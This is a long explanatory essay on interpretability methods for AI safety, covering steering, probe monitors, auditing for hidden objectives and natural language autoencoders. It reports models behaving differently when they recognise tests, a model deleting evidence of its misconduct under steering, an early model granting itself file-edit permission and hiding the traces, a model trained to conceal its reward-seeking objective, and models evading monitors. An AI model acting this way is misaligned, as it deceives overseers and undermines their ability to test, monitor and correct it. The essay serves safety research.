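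The first test used networks that decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. The researchers wrote six algorithms, four based on sorting and two on counting, and made 100 networks for each. All the networks were at least 96% accurate, so their behaviour barely distinguished them. Congruity was high between networks with the same algorithm, averaged 0.43 between different sorting algorithms, and was 0.01 between sorting and counting algorithms.

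The second test used sentences like the one about Ann and Ben. Congruity averaged 0.73 within the Pythia family and 0.92 within the GPT-2 family, but only 0.13 between the two families. This is consistent with earlier studies that found a different circuit in each family. Two pairs of models from different families scored unexpectedly high, for unknown reasons. If such results hold up, researchers could study a small Pythia model and apply the interpretation to one more than ten times as large.

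The paper also proves when representations are a reliable guide to interpretations. Up to some error terms, very different representations imply different interpretations. Similar representations imply similar interpretations only if neither interpretation is so coarse that very different networks can implement it. In practice, the method also depends on knowing which components are irrelevant, which means relying on a circuit that may not be the only one. A high score shows that two networks work alike but not how they work, so anyone who misunderstands the small model will misunderstand the large one too.

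### When the task changes

The main objection to task-relative equivalence is that nobody knows every question that will matter once a system is in use. After a distribution shift, readouts that agreed on every earlier question can disagree on a new one. This happened with the two courtyard rewards when the weather changed, and the two reporters in the diamond example agree until a thief swaps the diamond for a perfect fake. Joshi and colleagues give the same explanation for why sparse-autoencoder probes fail on new kinds of input.

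Defenders can reply that researchers can look for such splits in advance. Given a new question, researchers can check whether the members of E give different answers and, if so, run an experiment for which the members predict different results. Suppose the researchers in the first example now want the model to stop recognising tests without changing how it responds to tone. The rotations give different directions to remove. To find the correct one, the researchers can take pairs of prompts that differ only in whether they are tests and swap the activations along one direction at a time. Swapping along the correct direction transfers the whole difference along the test axis, while swapping along a direction 45 degrees away transfers only half.

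Joshi and colleagues compare this to telling apart two iron filings, only one of which is magnetised. The filings look and weigh the same, and people can tell them apart only by using a magnet. What people can identify therefore depends on what they can do to the system.

The reply works best when researchers know what E contains. For rewards, Skalse and colleagues' theorems describe every member of E for many kinds of data. Nobody has such a description for a large network. Researchers there can compare only the explanations they have thought of, so finding no disagreement among those is weak evidence that E contains none. The experiment may also be impossible, because researchers may not be able to write prompts that differ only in whether they are tests, and nobody can reliably label the perfect fake.

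Grimm and colleagues' result suggests that the two sides differ largely in degree. Many models are right for one policy and one function, but fewer remain as more policies and functions are added, until only the true model is left. Unique identification is therefore task-relative equivalence for a task that includes every question. Someone who expects more varied uses needs a narrower class of models, and so needs more evidence.

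Even a cautious developer may not need to resolve all of the ambiguity. Potential shaping leaves optimal policies unchanged in every environment, as long as γ stays the same, so a developer who cares only about those policies can ignore it. But the ambiguity about mud matters as soon as the weather changes.

The remaining dispute is about how to handle questions that nobody can list in advance. Nobody can test them one by one, but an assumption can settle many of them at once. For example, assuming that rewards depend only on the state and the action removes the ambiguity about mud for every possible courtyard. But if people care whether the robot arrives muddy, the assumption is false. The learned reward for crossing is then 4 in any weather, so the robot will cross the wetter courtyard when it should stay put.

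## What different safety uses require

How much ambiguity is acceptable in a representation depends on its use. Changing a model's behaviour requires only a direction that has the intended effect, while showing that the model contains no dangerous plan requires accounting for everything in it. Monitoring a model in use and auditing it for a hidden objective fall between the two.

### Changing behaviour

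Developers often test a model in staged scenarios that give it a chance to misbehave, such as by deleting evidence of its own misconduct. If the model recognises the scenario as a test, it may behave well for that reason alone, and the result then predicts little about real use. Anthropic encountered this problem with its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. The model took no misaligned action on any of 100 such prompts, but more than 80% of the time it said that it might be in a test.

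To find out whether this recognition affected the model's behaviour, researchers tried to suppress it. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* lists 14 directions in activation space that the researchers suspected of representing it. Ten were sparse autoencoder (SAE) features with labels such as "Fake or suspicious content". The other four came from pairs of prompts; one was the activations for "The following is a fictional scenario" minus those for "The following is a real scenario". The researchers then steered the model away from one direction at a time, at every token, and repeated the test.

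Steering against any of the 14 directions made the model mention tests less often. Steering against some of them also led to misaligned actions, at rates mostly between 0% and 5% but as high as 8–9%. In one scenario, the model played a company assistant that had shared trade secrets with students, and a maintenance window let it delete the evidence without leaving a log. It normally refused to do so, but when the researchers suppressed a direction representing being tested, it carried out its routine tasks and then deleted the files.

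The aim here is to find out whether the model would act differently if it did not recognise the test. The direction removed can mean "test", "fiction" or a blend of the two, as long as removing it removes the recognition and nothing else that affects the behaviour. The danger is a mixture such as v = t + 0.3c, where t stands for recognising a test and c for caution about breaking rules. Subtracting v also removes some of the caution, so misconduct could rise even if recognising the test had no effect on the model's behaviour.

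The simplest side effect to rule out is damage to the model, which becomes incoherent if pushed hard enough in any direction. The researchers discarded garbled transcripts and, as a control, steered against ten random SAE features at the same strength as the other SAE features. Steering against the random features reduced talk of tests less than steering against the others and produced no misaligned actions, so a push of that size does not cause misconduct by itself. The control is weaker for the directions from prompt pairs, which the researchers did not scale to the same length. According to Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, one of those directions worked best.

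Random directions can't rule out a loss of caution, because few of them would contain much of c. Anthropic instead looks at where the directions came from. The prompt pairs do not mention good or bad conduct, and the texts that activate the SAE features don't suggest that the features encode ethics. Anthropic thinks this makes a mixture less likely but still possible.

Comparing different tests gives further evidence. In scenarios about financial crime, the model mentioned tests only 10% of the time, and steering caused no misconduct. A general loss of caution would probably have had some effect there, whereas a loss of test recognition would have changed little. A more direct check would be to apply the same steering in situations that the model already treats as real, where removing t alone should change nothing. *Tim Hua's Shortform* describes training models to act differently under evaluation.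 Because researchers know how such a model behaves in advance, they can also use it to check whether steering brings out the behaviour they trained.

The 8% figure comes from eight cases in 100, which is compatible with a true rate of about 4% to 15%. It was also the highest of 14 results, so chance probably raised it. Google DeepMind concludes that the original tests measured evaluation awareness instead of alignment. Anthropic's more moderate reading fits the data better, because even the most effective steering left Sonnet 4.5 below the rate of about 11% for its predecessor, Sonnet 4, and an earlier training snapshot of Sonnet 4.5 reacted more strongly to the same steering. Some of the improvement therefore seems to have been real.

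Test recognition has remained a problem in newer models. In Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model from April 2026, Anthropic's probe found signs of it 8–17% of the time, according to the blog Astral Codex Ten, and researchers again checked what happened when they suppressed it. In November 2026, the outputs of Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, two versions of one model, included suspicions of being tested more often than those of any other recent Claude model. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) adds that Anthropic thinks this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict.

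### Monitoring

A monitor has to decide whether each request or answer involves something like deception or an attempt to do harm. A probe can do this with little compute by multiplying each activation in h by a weight in w, adding the results, and raising an alarm if the total, w·h, exceeds a threshold. After any invertible linear remixing of the activations, a probe with adjusted weights can raise the same alarms, so monitoring doesn't need individual coordinates with fixed meanings.

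A monitor does need to give correct answers on inputs that nobody has tested. Suppose one coordinate measures how harmful a request is and another measures how rude it is. In the training examples, every harmful request is also rude, with activations (1, 1), and every harmless one is polite, with activations (0, 0). The weights (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.5, 0.5) all separate these examples perfectly. But a polite request for help with a poisoning has activations (1, 0), so it scores 1, 0 and 0.5 under those weights, and with a threshold of 0.6 only the weights (1, 0) catch it. Google DeepMind gives the example of a lie detector that reacts only to explicit admissions, which would do very well on a benchmark but miss strategic deception.

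Such errors matter more when harmful requests are rare. Suppose one request in 10,000 is harmful, and a probe catches 95% of these while raising a false alarm for 1% of the rest. In a million requests, it catches 95 harmful ones and raises about 10,000 false alarms. The probe is useful for choosing which requests to inspect more closely. But if ordinary traffic changed enough to double the false-alarm rate, someone would have about 10,000 more requests to inspect.

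Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) seemed to offer a way to exclude the wrong probes. If one SAE feature stood for harm and another for rudeness, researchers could build a harm probe from a few features they understood and leave rudeness out. Google DeepMind's interpretability team predicted that such probes would generalise better to new kinds of input, but reports that this was mostly wrong. In 2025, Subhash Kantamneni and colleagues also found no such advantage under distribution shift.

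This is stronger evidence against using SAE features in monitors than against the identifiability view. Many SAE features change with the random seed, so they lack the guarantee that view requires, and a feature labelled "harmful request" may itself respond to rudeness. But better guarantees have not yet produced better monitors either. The sparse shift autoencoder, which has a uniqueness theorem under stated assumptions, matched refusal labels much worse than an ordinary probe. For now, the best evidence that a monitor works is good performance on kinds of input that its training did not include.

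Many monitors do not use activations. Developers typically have one AI model review another's actions and written reasoning, as *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), explains. The institute has tracked the properties that make this review possible, and *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of them are weakening, some faster than the institute had anticipated. Probes are a natural supplement because they don't depend on what a model writes. But training a model against a readout can make the readout unreliable, because the model can lower its score by encoding the concept differently.

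### Auditing for a hidden objective

An auditor looks for a fault without knowing what it is. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues set up a practice case by training a variant of Claude Haiku 3.5 to have a hidden objective and asking other researchers to find it.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes how the model acquired its objective. The model first learned from invented documents about a fictional Oxford study of reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training. The study listed 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share, such as a preference for chocolate in recipes and against advising people to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these biases and to conceal that it was doing so. An auditor who noticed the chocolate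 had found only one effect of the underlying objective, which was to do whatever reward models would score highly.

Three of the four teams could examine the model's weights and training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only prompt the model, and failed. With only one team in that position, the result is suggestive at best, and it does not show whether the weights or the data mattered more. Later work with AI agents as auditors suggested that the data did. An SAE helped the agents only when its own training data included the invented documents. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore worry that SAEs may mainly be a complicated way of searching for incriminating data.

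Auditors can work with a good deal of ambiguity because they can check their leads. "It wants high scores" and "it exploits scoring errors" are different descriptions, but either could lead an auditor to the invented study. If a check exposes a false lead, the auditor has lost only time. Ambiguity is dangerous when nobody can check whether a motive is real or invented.

### Describing activations in words

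Anthropic now also audits models with natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which turn activations into text. An NLA consists of two modified copies of the language model. One copy, the verbaliser, receives an activation vector h and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens. The other, the reconstructor, produces an estimate ĥ of the original vector from the description alone. Training minimises the average of ‖h − ĥ‖². The trained NLAs recovered 60–80% of the variance in the activations.

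This objective doesn't require the description to be true or even readable. In some early experiments, the text became gibberish while the reconstruction improved. The researchers avoided this by first training the verbaliser on readable descriptions by Claude Opus 4.5, which they had asked to imagine what a language model would be "thinking about" as it read a text. They also checked for hidden codes by paraphrasing descriptions and translating them into French. This made the reconstructions only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the words' ordinary meanings.

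Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that, in the hidden-objective test, AI agents with no access to the training data found the objective in 12–15% of attempts with an NLA and under 3% without one, even when they had other interpretability tools. The NLA's own training did not include the invented documents, although it began as a copy of a model trained on them. It did not help agents find more of the odd behaviours, but it helped them connect the behaviours to a common cause. An NLA for a later layer mentioned individual biases without revealing the objective, so an auditor who chose that layer would probably have missed the objective.

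Descriptions have also provided leads in audits of real models. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The descriptions suggested that the model had inferred, well before it answered, that the user's first language was Russian. This clue led researchers to faulty training data in which someone had translated the questions into English but not the answers. Once they had found the data, their explanation no longer depended on the descriptions.

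A claim about motives is harder to confirm. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* describes how an early version of Mythos Preview gave itself permission to edit a file, then removed the traces and called this innocent tidying. SAE features for "concealment" and "strategic manipulation" were active, and an NLA described the action as a "cleanup to avoid detection". The two methods agree, which is useful evidence, but both examine the same model's activations and could share an error. *Claude Fable 5* reports a similar result for Mythos 5, whose activations indicated that it recognised some reckless or destructive actions as transgressions while carrying them out.

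### How researchers check the descriptions

A good reconstruction shows that a description picks out the right activation, but a description can do that without being accurate. People can pick out a guest at a party as "the man drinking champagne" even if his glass contains sparkling water. Šekrst and Geld (2026) object to the reconstruction test for this reason in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*.

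In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a monitoring model compared the true description of an activation with descriptions of other activations, using 40 conversations. The true description won all 320 comparisons. But when the alternatives were fluent descriptions with one, two or four false claims, it won only 56–64% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Reconstruction thus leaves true and false descriptions of the same activation in one equivalence class.

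Part of the problem is that the reconstructor makes a single best guess. Suppose one description fits activations of −1 and 1 equally well, and another fits a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. The best guess is 0 in both cases, with an average squared error of 1, so the reconstruction score can't distinguish the descriptions. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) instead train the verbaliser using the whole distribution of activations that fit a description. This limited the growth of invented claims during training in three model families.

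Auditors can check some claims against the text that the model was processing. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that NLAs invent details at a substantial rate. Broad themes were more reliable than names or quotations, and claims that recurred across nearby tokens were more often true. When they deleted claims one at a time, deleting a true claim harmed reconstruction more on average than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to judge single claims. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) also examines what the overall score reveals about each claim, and treats whether a description captures what the model computes next as a separate question.

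Interventions can address that second question. In one experiment, Opus 4.6 had to complete a rhyme, and the description indicated that it planned to end with "rabbit". The researchers changed the description to refer to a mouse, reconstructed activations from both versions and added the difference to the model's own activations. When the steering was strong enough, the model stopped using "rabbit" and most often chose "mouse" or "house", but the steering succeeded only about half the time.

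The edit contained the word "mouse", so it might simply have made that word more likely. Another experiment avoided this problem. A user asked for an odd number, but according to the instructions, even numbers would earn a reward, and the model usually gave an even one. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description, and the resulting direction made odd answers much more common than a random direction did. But the original setup was fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

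Nobody can directly observe whether a model recognises a test, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed conditions that should affect recognition. In a test of destructive coding, descriptions indicated recognition 16% of the time, even though the model never mentioned it. In ordinary use of Claude, the figure was under 1%. Rewriting the prompts for eleven evaluations to make them more realistic lowered the rate or left it unchanged. Steering towards or away from test recognition moved the rate as expected in all six evaluations where they tried both. The steering result shows that the descriptions track the steering direction, but researchers still need separate evidence of what that direction means.

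These measurements are better for comparing conditions than for estimating how often a model recognises that it is being tested. In a blackmail scenario, the NLA detected less recognition than the model openly expressed, apparently because the researchers sampled only 50 tokens from answers thousands of tokens long.

More training does not reliably make the descriptions more useful. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) tests whether descriptions reveal knowledge the model has not expressed, show that a hint misled it, or expose something it silently made up. Performance on all the tests improved early in training, but prolonged training worsened some results. The paper also develops several extensions of the method, including one that uses activations from several layers and positions and another that reduces the number of false claims.

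### Showing that no dangerous plan is present

One confirmed example shows that a model has a fault, but a failed search is weak evidence that it has none. Suppose auditors think there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden objective. Suppose also that their search would find such an objective 15% of the time, about the success rate with an NLA, and would never raise a false alarm. If the search finds nothing, the probability falls only to 8.6%.

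Repeating the search helps if the attempts are independent. Twenty failed searches would then reduce the probability to 0.4%. But if there is also a one-in-five chance that the tool cannot detect this kind of objective at all, perhaps because the auditors chose the wrong layer, twenty failed searches leave a probability of 2.5%, and further attempts with the same tool cannot bring it below about 2.2%.

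Assurance requires ruling out a dangerous plan under every account of the model that fits the evidence. Verifying one representation does little to establish this. For example, showing by intervention that a certain direction makes the model more honest would provide no information about a plan stored elsewhere. Uniqueness is not enough either. The guarantee for sparse shift autoencoders covers only concepts that vary across the pairs of texts, so it could miss a plan that never varies there. Assurance needs a complete account of what in the network could lead to dangerous behaviour.

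Current methods leave much unexplained. An NLA that recovers 80% of the variance could still miss a rarely active plan, which might account for far less than 1%. SAEs also leave substantial errors, and Google DeepMind's team sees no sign of eliminating them. Models may also be unable to put some information into words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give the example of a backdoor, which makes a model misbehave when it encounters a secret trigger. The model may be unable to describe the trigger even if other methods can detect it.

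Methods that read activations also have limited coverage. NLAs take too much compute to run on every token of a transcript longer than about ten thousand tokens. Activations also exist only for inputs that someone has run. If no test includes the trigger for a dangerous behaviour, the recorded activations may contain no trace of it. Even a perfect reading of them would then miss the behaviour, and researchers would have to find it in the weights.

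Developers therefore argue for a weaker conclusion, that the risk is low. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) on Mythos Preview considers experience with earlier models, monitoring during training and the model's capabilities, including whether it can keep secrets and reason without writing its reasoning down. This evidence can support a claim of low risk without showing that no dangerous plan exists, because a model might be unable to carry out a plan unnoticed. Anthropic also rated the risk from Mythos 5.2 as low, based on training monitoring, reviews of internal transcripts, external tests and interpretability research.

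The argument can weaken even if nobody finds a plan. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger Zvi writes that Anthropic updates a list of eight claims for each new model. Mythos 5.2 was better at acting covertly than earlier models, and its greater capabilities weakened several of the claims, but Anthropic considered the overall conclusion secure because it had more support than it needed. Zvi largely agrees for this model, but worries that considering only what changed since the last model could lead people to keep relying on an argument that is no longer credible. The UK institute's reported decline in monitorability adds to this concern, because the claim that a model could not act unnoticed depends partly on how well people can monitor it.

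The table compares what each use requires.

| Use | Required equivalence class | Available evidence | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing behaviour | Directions that have the same effect on the target behaviour, without relevant side effects | Steering with random controls, several test sets and models with known behaviour | The direction also affects something else, such as caution |
| Monitoring | Readouts that give the same alarms on every input the system will meet | Tests on kinds of input absent from training | The readout follows a cue that stops accompanying the concept |
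| Auditing | Descriptions that lead to the same checkable fault | Blind searches for implanted objectives, training data and agreement between methods | The search misses the fault or suggests a false motive that nobody can check |
| Assurance | Complete accounts that all agree that there is no dangerous plan | Indirect evidence from failed searches, monitoring and limits on capabilities | The plan lies in an unexamined part of the model or depends on an untested input |

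## The research each view favours

Interpretability tools can already help researchers change and audit models, but they cannot show that a model contains no dangerous plan. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team argued for improving the uses of these tools that people can test now, while Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, argued for aiming at a full understanding of how networks work.

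### The case for proxy tasks

Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind spent years trying to reverse-engineer networks completely and found the results disappointing. It now recommends that researchers start from a goal that matters for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most tasks. They then choose a proxy task, an objective test on today's models that tracks progress towards the goal. If the goal is that future models behave the same whether or not someone is testing them, the proxy task might be to stop a current model from behaving differently when tested. The team recommends trying simple methods first, such as rewriting the prompt, reading the model's written reasoning, steering the model or training a probe. Researchers would invent something more complicated only when those fail.

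Much of the argument comes from the team's own work on sparse autoencoders (SAEs). For much of 2024, the team judged SAEs by how accurately they rebuilt activations from a given number of features. The scores improved, but nobody could say what a lower error meant for understanding a model, or how low it had to go. The team learned more from practical tests, where SAE probes mostly generalised no better than ordinary ones and SAEs did poorly at making models forget selected knowledge. SAEs were good at revealing things nobody had thought to look for, such as internal signals for whether a model knows facts about a particular person. The team cut back its SAE research because the benefits seemed too small for the effort the field was spending.

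Nanda's team also doubts that complete reverse-engineering is achievable, because self-repair makes interventions hard to interpret, networks may spread a concept over several layers, and current models work through long chains of reasoning and calls to outside tools. The team argues that an additional researcher would probably do more good by working on proxy tasks, though it does not rule out complete reverse-engineering or want work on it to stop.

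The team wants its research to pay off within about ten years, and gives particular weight to the possibility of AGI within two to five years. It thinks its advice would mostly still apply if AGI took longer, because research with frequent feedback also makes faster progress towards distant goals. The SAE experience only partly supports this. Reconstruction error was a poor measure of progress, but a better measure of understanding might have corrected the mistake as well as a practical task did.

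### The case for full understanding

In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Gao compares the choice of methods to two ways of debugging a program. Printing a few values at a time gives a fragmentary and sometimes misleading picture. A debugger shows the program's state directly and often reveals that several assumptions were wrong. Gao thinks understanding a network's mechanisms would help most when the model's behaviour fits several hypotheses, for example when it might be behaving well only to avoid suspicion.

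He also expects fixes based on understanding to last longer than fixes that work for unknown reasons. Someone who fixes software by changing settings at random can't predict when the fix will stop working. A developer who knew why an alignment method worked could tell which changes in the next model might break it.

Gao argues that researchers can get feedback on ambitious research. They can replace a feature's activations with the values that its written explanation predicts, and check whether the model still performs well. They can also apply causal scrubbing to a proposed circuit. Every existing method scores zero on the strictest of these tests, so researchers use weaker ones and try to progress to stricter ones. Gao thinks this leaves plenty of room for measurable progress, though it also shows how far researchers are from full understanding.

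His main evidence of progress is that circuits have become much smaller. In 2022, a circuit for sentences like the one about Ann and Ben had more than two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each, or over 1,500 channels in all, and left the MLPs unexplained. His team can now explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. But the newer circuits come from models that the team trained to be easy to read, which accounts for part of the reduction.

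A reader's comment below the post argues that full human understanding is unattainable. If full understanding means being able to answer any question about the system, no person can hold that much detail. If it means being able to answer one question given enough time, the person still has to show that no hidden structure elsewhere in the network would change the answer. A weaker goal would be answers that are better supported than those from other methods. The commenter thinks even this is hard in practice, because of self-repair and attention heads that work against the correct answer. The commenter then asks how this goal would differ from the pragmatic one.

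The objection is strong against anyone who expects interpretability to prove that a model is safe, because such a proof would have to rule out hidden structure everywhere. It is weaker against the debugging argument, because a programmer can find a fault without understanding the whole program. Biology, the comparison in Nanda's interview with Robert Wiblin, has also been extremely useful without a complete account of any organism. The commenter also likes most of the ambitious research and expects much of it to apply to very different future systems. The two camps therefore disagree more about how to describe the projects' goal and how many people should work on them than about which projects should exist.

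Another commenter makes a better case for ambitious work. Many practical methods find a warning signal and then train the model to reduce it, which also rewards the model for hiding the signal. Researchers who understood the cause of the bad behaviour could correct that instead. How much this matters depends on how developers use the signal. If a probe only raises alarms, training doesn't push the model to evade it, although developers who keep choosing the models with the fewest alarms apply some pressure indirectly.

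### What success on a proxy task shows

Joshi and colleagues argue that the pragmatic programme implicitly relies on identifiability. Success on a proxy task supports a conclusion about the real goal only if it rules out other internal explanations that would succeed on the proxy but fail on the goal. They give the example of SAE probes failing under distribution shift, which they think identifiability theory makes predictable.

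Joshi and colleagues are right that the value of a success depends on what it excludes, but a success can be valuable without excluding every alternative. Suppose researchers give a new lie detector a 50% chance of working on a future model's strategic deception, and that any detector that would work also passes today's benchmark. If 90% of the detectors that would fail later also pass, passing raises the chance to only 53%. If 10% of them pass, it raises the chance to 91%. Experiments can exclude alternatives without a theorem. Three tests that each reject half of the bad detectors and none of the good ones would raise the chance from 50% to 89%, as long as passing one test doesn't make a bad detector more likely to pass the others.

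Google DeepMind's criterion for a good proxy is similar. Researchers should ask whether success on the proxy would make them more confident about the final goal, and should regularly look for ways they could succeed on the proxy without making progress toward that goal. This is hard to apply in practice because nobody can test detectors on models that do not exist yet, so nobody knows what share of bad ones would pass.

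Joshi and colleagues offer identifiability results as a way around this difficulty, since a theorem supports a claim regardless of the model's size or the amount of data. But a theorem's assumptions can depend on both. Sparse shift autoencoders, for instance, need texts that vary each concept separately and a model that encodes concepts linearly, which a larger model might not do. Researchers would therefore have to check whether the assumptions still hold instead of whether the method still works, which is an improvement if the assumptions are easier to check. They often are for known concepts, because researchers can look for texts in which one concept changes without the other, but researchers can't do this for a concept nobody has thought of.

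### The premises behind the choice

Short timelines are the clearest reason to favour proxy tasks. If AGI may arrive within a few years, a crude monitor that works today is more useful than a complete theory that arrives too late. Supporters of ambitious work need either more time or faster research. One of Gao's commenters counts on both, and suggests that a research programme is promising if it could succeed with ten years of effort and a lot of AI labour. But AI labour would speed up practical research too, so it doesn't settle the choice. It should help most where a computer can score the results, as with Gao's tests of circuits, though AI systems could also find ways to raise the scores without explaining anything.

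Both programmes need future models to resemble current ones. Results from proxy tasks carry over if future models fail in similar ways, and knowledge of mechanisms carries over if they compute in similar ways. Neither similarity is certain. Even the small Pythia and GPT-2 models appear to complete the sentences about Ann and Ben by different means. Such differences don't defeat Gao's argument, because someone who knows the mechanism behind a safety method can check whether a new model lacks it. But someone has to check each new model.

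The best reason to demand identification is the harm that an undetected failure could do. If a monitor misses some spam, users complain and the developer fixes it, so trial and error is enough. If it misses a model's plan to escape human control, there may be no second attempt. Earlier successes are least reliable as evidence in these high-stakes cases. A guarantee is therefore more valuable, but no easier to get, and a developer who needs one and can't get it has a reason to rely on other safeguards or to hold the model back.

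### Research on identification

Anyone who accepts that last premise should fund causal representation learning, which studies when data are enough to identify the factors that produced them. Joshi and colleagues propose combining it with interpretability, and answers to several of their questions would be directly useful. One question is whether researchers could predict which prompts an edit to a model's stored facts will affect before they make it. Theories of transportability, which give conditions for a causal effect to carry over from one setting to another, might answer this, and researchers could test the answer against the many known failures of editing.

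Another question is whether interventions can be combined. Edits to stored facts do not combine reliably, but researchers can often add the weight changes that a model learned from separate tasks. A developer who steers a model both towards honesty and away from recognising tests would want to know whether the two changes will combine reliably. Joshi and colleagues ask whether overlap between the two directions predicts problems when they are combined, and whether stronger identifiability makes combined steering more reliable.

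Theories of shared concepts, such as Wentworth and Lorell's work on natural latents, belong to the same group of bets. They could show which human concepts a model's knowledge must determine, and so which questions an honest readout could answer. They mainly need evidence from trained networks, because a theorem about idealised agents does not show which of its conditions real models meet.

### Networks trained to be readable

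Developers could also change the network instead of the method for reading it. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained small language models on Python code with most weights forced to zero. After each training step they kept only the largest weights in every matrix, keeping fewer as training continued. In the sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 was nonzero. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) explains that each neuron then has only a few dozen connections, instead of the thousands in an ordinary network. This makes the model less likely to spread one concept over many neurons.

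The researchers tested the models on 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two ways of continuing some code. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could perform it, freezing every other part of the network at its average activation. Each circuit's nodes were single neurons or channels, and its edges were individual non-zero weights. Circuits in the sparse models were about one-sixteenth the size of those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well.

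The clearest circuit decides whether a piece of quoted text should end with a single or a double quotation mark. It has 12 nodes and 9 edges, and works as follows:

1. Near the start of the network, one neuron detects any opening quotation mark. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. In a later layer, an attention head uses the detector to find the opening mark, and copies the other neuron's signal to the end of the text.
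3. The sign of the copied signal determines the closing mark.

The model still performed these tasks with everything outside the circuits frozen, and performed badly when the researchers disabled only the circuits. The second result rules out a second complete circuit elsewhere in the network. It doesn't rule out a different description of the same parts, and the tiny XOR networks show that even a very small network can have many such descriptions. But the 12-node circuit has only 4,096 subsets of nodes, so researchers could check every smaller circuit within it, which is impossible in a large model.

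A second circuit provides the best evidence for Gao's claim that understanding carries over. The model has to close a flat list with one bracket and a nested list with two. One channel detects opening brackets, an attention head averages its value over the tokens so far, and a later head checks whether the average is high enough to indicate nesting. The model should therefore close a long nested list with only one bracket, because the extra tokens lower the average. Two opening brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but two among 40 give 0.05, which is less than the 0.1 for a single bracket among 10.

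The researchers had predicted this mistake from the mechanism, and the full model did make it on long lists. Ordinary models of similar ability, whose circuits the researchers had not traced, made it too. Google DeepMind's team would accept this as a successful proxy task, since it counts testable predictions about a model as a way of measuring understanding.

A sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as an ordinary model of the same ability, and Gao and colleagues think such models are unlikely ever to match the most capable ones. They have not managed to keep models readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. Interpreting each of three circuits took about a day of a researcher's time, even though the team had picked them because they looked simple. The main channels in the bracket circuit have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and the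 team doubts that anyone could have traced the circuit without knowing the task.

To make the work useful for ordinary models, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside an existing one, with "bridges" that translate activations between the two at every layer. When they changed the sparse model's channel for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the ordinary model, that model became much more likely to write a single mark where a double one belonged. A similar test on another task had a weaker effect. These results are preliminary. A bridge is also a learned map, so, as with other learned maps, the translated change may control the ordinary model through a route that the model does not normally use.

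Gao and colleagues suggest building readable models as capable as GPT-3, to learn which kinds of circuit to look for in larger ones. An option that needs less compute is a bridged model that covers only one important subject, such as deception or refusal. They also acknowledge that capable models may do complex things in ways that no simple description can capture.

### Research on verification, and shared work

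Someone who accepts the pragmatic premises would put more money into research on models with planted behaviours. Training on invented documents, the technique that gave Claude Haiku 3.5 its hidden objective, lets researchers study deception, or a model's ability to recognise tests, while knowing what was planted. Google DeepMind also suggests trying to extract harmful knowledge from a model that has learned not to reveal it, which doesn't require planting anything. Planted behaviours may be easier to find than those a model develops by itself, so a method that finds both kinds is more convincing than one that finds only planted ones.

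The view that verification by intervention is enough also favours benchmarks that derive a prediction from an explanation and score the result. For example, if one direction controls refusal, removing it should make the model answer requests that it used to refuse. The same tests can compare steering vectors, probes and SAEs, and the simplest method often does well, as it did in Anthropic's experiment on test recognition.

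Supporters of both views have good reasons to fund much of this research together. Models with planted behaviours give identifiability theorists a concept inside a real language model whose presence they can confirm, which they otherwise lack. They could check whether a method with a uniqueness theorem recovers the planted concept, and whether it fails when the data violate the theorem's assumptions. Pragmatic researchers would learn from the same experiment when a probe that needs little compute is enough.

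Both sides should also want experiments for which rival explanations predict different results. If every candidate passes a benchmark, a pragmatist learns little about the final goal, and a theorist can't narrow the equivalence class of explanations that fit the evidence. Joshi and colleagues want researchers to evaluate SAEs better and constrain them more tightly rather than abandon them, and Google DeepMind still values SAEs for discovery.

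### Are ordinary neurons already readable?

On 15 October 2026, Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, published an essay arguing that ordinary networks are much more readable than the field had assumed. For years, researchers had thought that most neurons were polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation was superposition, in which a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by letting the concepts overlap. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) became popular largely because they offered a way to separate the overlapping concepts.

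Cammarata helped establish this view with a neuron in an image model that responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. He now thinks it responds to a V shape. Pool-table corners and the noses of bullet trains also activate it, while round shapes inhibit it. According to Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, he revised the essay on 30 October to clarify that the neuron does detect cats and cars, which share the V shape.

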